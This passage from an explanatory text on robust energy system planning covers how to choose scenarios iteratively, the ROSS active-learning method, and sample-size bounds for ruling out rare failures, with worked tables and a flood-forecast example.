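Planners can also find out which scenarios they need by testing a design. *Robust Energy System Design via Semi-infinite Programming* (2024) explains that nobody can reliably pick the worst periods for an energy system in advance, because they depend on its design. For example, a system with a lot of solar power struggles in a dark week, while a system with a lot of wind power struggles in a calm week. Planners can instead optimise for a few scenarios, test the resulting design on all the others, add those in which it fails, and optimise again. The paper attributes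 such a procedure to Bahl and co-authors (2016), who repeated it until the design could meet demand in every historical scenario.

Suppose the toy utility can build any amount and wants the smallest maximum regret over 81 scenarios, with demands of 60, 61 and so on up to 140. It starts with the middle scenario.

| Round | Demands used to choose the plan | Capacity | Largest regret in all 81 scenarios | Demand to add |
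|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 120, at a demand of 140 | 140 |
| 2 | 100 and 140 | 130 | 70, at a demand of 60 | 60 |
| 3 | 60, 100 and 140 | 120 | 60, at demands of 60 and 140 | None |

After the third round, no omitted scenario has a larger regret than those in the set, so 120 is the right answer for the full set of 81. The utility never had to optimise over more than three scenarios at once. It still had to test each plan on all 81, but testing a fixed plan usually takes much less computing than finding a new one. The method saves more computing if the planner uses worst-case cost or a pass mark, because calculating regret also requires finding the cheapest plan for every scenario.

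Giudici, Castelletti and colleagues (2020) introduced ROSS (Robust Optimal Scenario Selection) in *An active learning approach for identifying the smallest subset of informative scenarios*. The algorithm searches a large set of scenarios for the smallest subset that a robust optimisation needs. It uses *active learning*, in which the results so far determine which cases to examine next, so it selects the subset during the optimisation instead of beforehand.

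They tested ROSS on a real off-grid energy system that combines diesel generators, renewable power and storage. ROSS needed 23% to 84% less computing than traditional robust optimisation, depending on how complex the robustness measure was. The scenarios it needed came from very small regions of the full set. According to Giudici's 2019 thesis, those regions also reveal the system's main weaknesses, and wind speed affects its performance more than any other climate variable. Like scenario discovery, ROSS therefore gives planners a short description of the dangerous futures, but it does so while choosing the plan.

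### Ruling out rare failures

All these methods choose from an existing set, so they can't find a failure that the set doesn't contain. If a plan fails in a share q of futures, the chance that it passes n random scenarios is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the planner can't yet rule out with 95% confidence:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Random scenarios passed, with no failures | Failure rate the planner can't rule out |
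|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 1,200 | 0.25% |

A plan that passes 20 random scenarios may still fail in up to 14% of futures, at 95% confidence. With a larger number of scenarios, n, this upper limit is about 3/n, so ruling out a failure rate ten times smaller takes ten times as many scenarios.

The table assumes that the scenarios had no influence on the plan. If the planner adjusted the plan until it passed the same 20 scenarios, passing them proves much less. The *scenario approach*, which comes from control engineering, covers this case. Suppose the plan consists of d quantities that can take any value, such as the capacities of ten power stations, and the planner finds the cheapest plan that passes all N random scenarios. Marco Campi, Simone Garatti and Maria Prandini showed in 2009 that the plan fails in at most a share ε of futures, with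 confidence 1 − β, if

N ≥ (2/ε) · (ln(1/β) + d).

For ten quantities, a failure rate of at most 5% and a one-in-a-million chance that the guarantee is wrong, this gives 40 × (13.8 + 10), or 953 scenarios.

The number of quantities matters because at most d of the scenarios determine the plan, much as a few scenarios determine a minimax plan. The other N − d act almost like new tests, but nobody knows in advance which scenarios will be decisive, so the formula requires extra scenarios.

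| Highest acceptable failure rate | Plan fixed before testing | 1 quantity optimised | 10 quantities | 50 quantities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 132 | 297 | 477 | 1,277 |
| 5% | 270 | 593 | 953 | 2,553 |
| 1% | 1,375 | 2,964 | 4,764 | 12,764 |

All the entries assume the same one-in-a-million chance of error. Reducing that chance to one in a billion adds only 276 scenarios to the 953. But lowering the failure rate ε increases the number of scenarios much faster, in proportion to 1/ε.

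The guarantee requires a *convex* problem, in which a mixture of two plans that both pass a scenario also passes it. Yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to build a line, break this condition. A planner with a finite list of M options can use a simpler bound. The chance that any option with a failure rate above ε passes all N scenarios is at most M(1 − ε)ᴺ. For 34 options, a 5% failure rate and the same confidence, 339 scenarios are enough. As with the bound for comparing average costs, the length of the list has little effect on the number of scenarios needed.

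### Ten forecasts and a 2% risk

Forecasters often run a weather model several times from slightly different starting points and count how many runs contain an event such as a flood. With ten runs, the estimated probability can only be a multiple of 10%, which is too coarse for people who need to act on small risks.

Suppose moving a hospital's equipment costs 1 and a flood would destroy equipment worth 50. Moving it is worthwhile whenever the chance of a flood is above 2%. If the true chance is 5%, ten runs will contain no flood 60% of the time, and a hospital relying on them will then wrongly do nothing. With 100 runs, it would act if at least three contained a flood, and would wrongly do nothing only 12% of the time.

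Ten runs are better suited to people who act only on larger risks. The toy utility should build 140 instead of 100 if the chance of high demand is above 25%. But if the true chance is 40%, the estimate from ten runs will still be 20% or less about one time in six.

### The distribution behind the guarantee

These calculations all assume that the planner draws scenarios from the probability distribution that will produce the real future, which nobody knows under deep uncertainty. When Frey and colleagues switched to another plausible distribution for the inputs, the average cost of the German system changed by a quarter, far more than the sampling error that 100 runs left in most of their indicators.

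A planner can allow for a limited error in the distribution from which the scenarios are drawn. Suppose no group of futures is more than k times as likely in reality as in that distribution. A plan with a failure rate of at most ε under the distribution then has a real failure rate of at most kε. If the planner thinks the distribution might understate some dangers by a factor of five and wants a real failure rate of at most 5%, the plan's failure rate under the distribution must be at most 1%. For ten quantities, that raises the requirement from 953 scenarios to 4,764. If the distribution leaves out a danger altogether, no finite k holds, and this method gives no bound on the real failure rate.

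One extreme scenario can sometimes replace the random ones. If a power station can meet a demand of 140, it can meet any lower demand, so one run at the highest plausible demand covers all the others. People still have to agree on the highest plausible demand, but not on how likely each demand is. This works only if the planner knows which direction of change is worse, which was not obvious for Dong and colleagues' 24-node grid.
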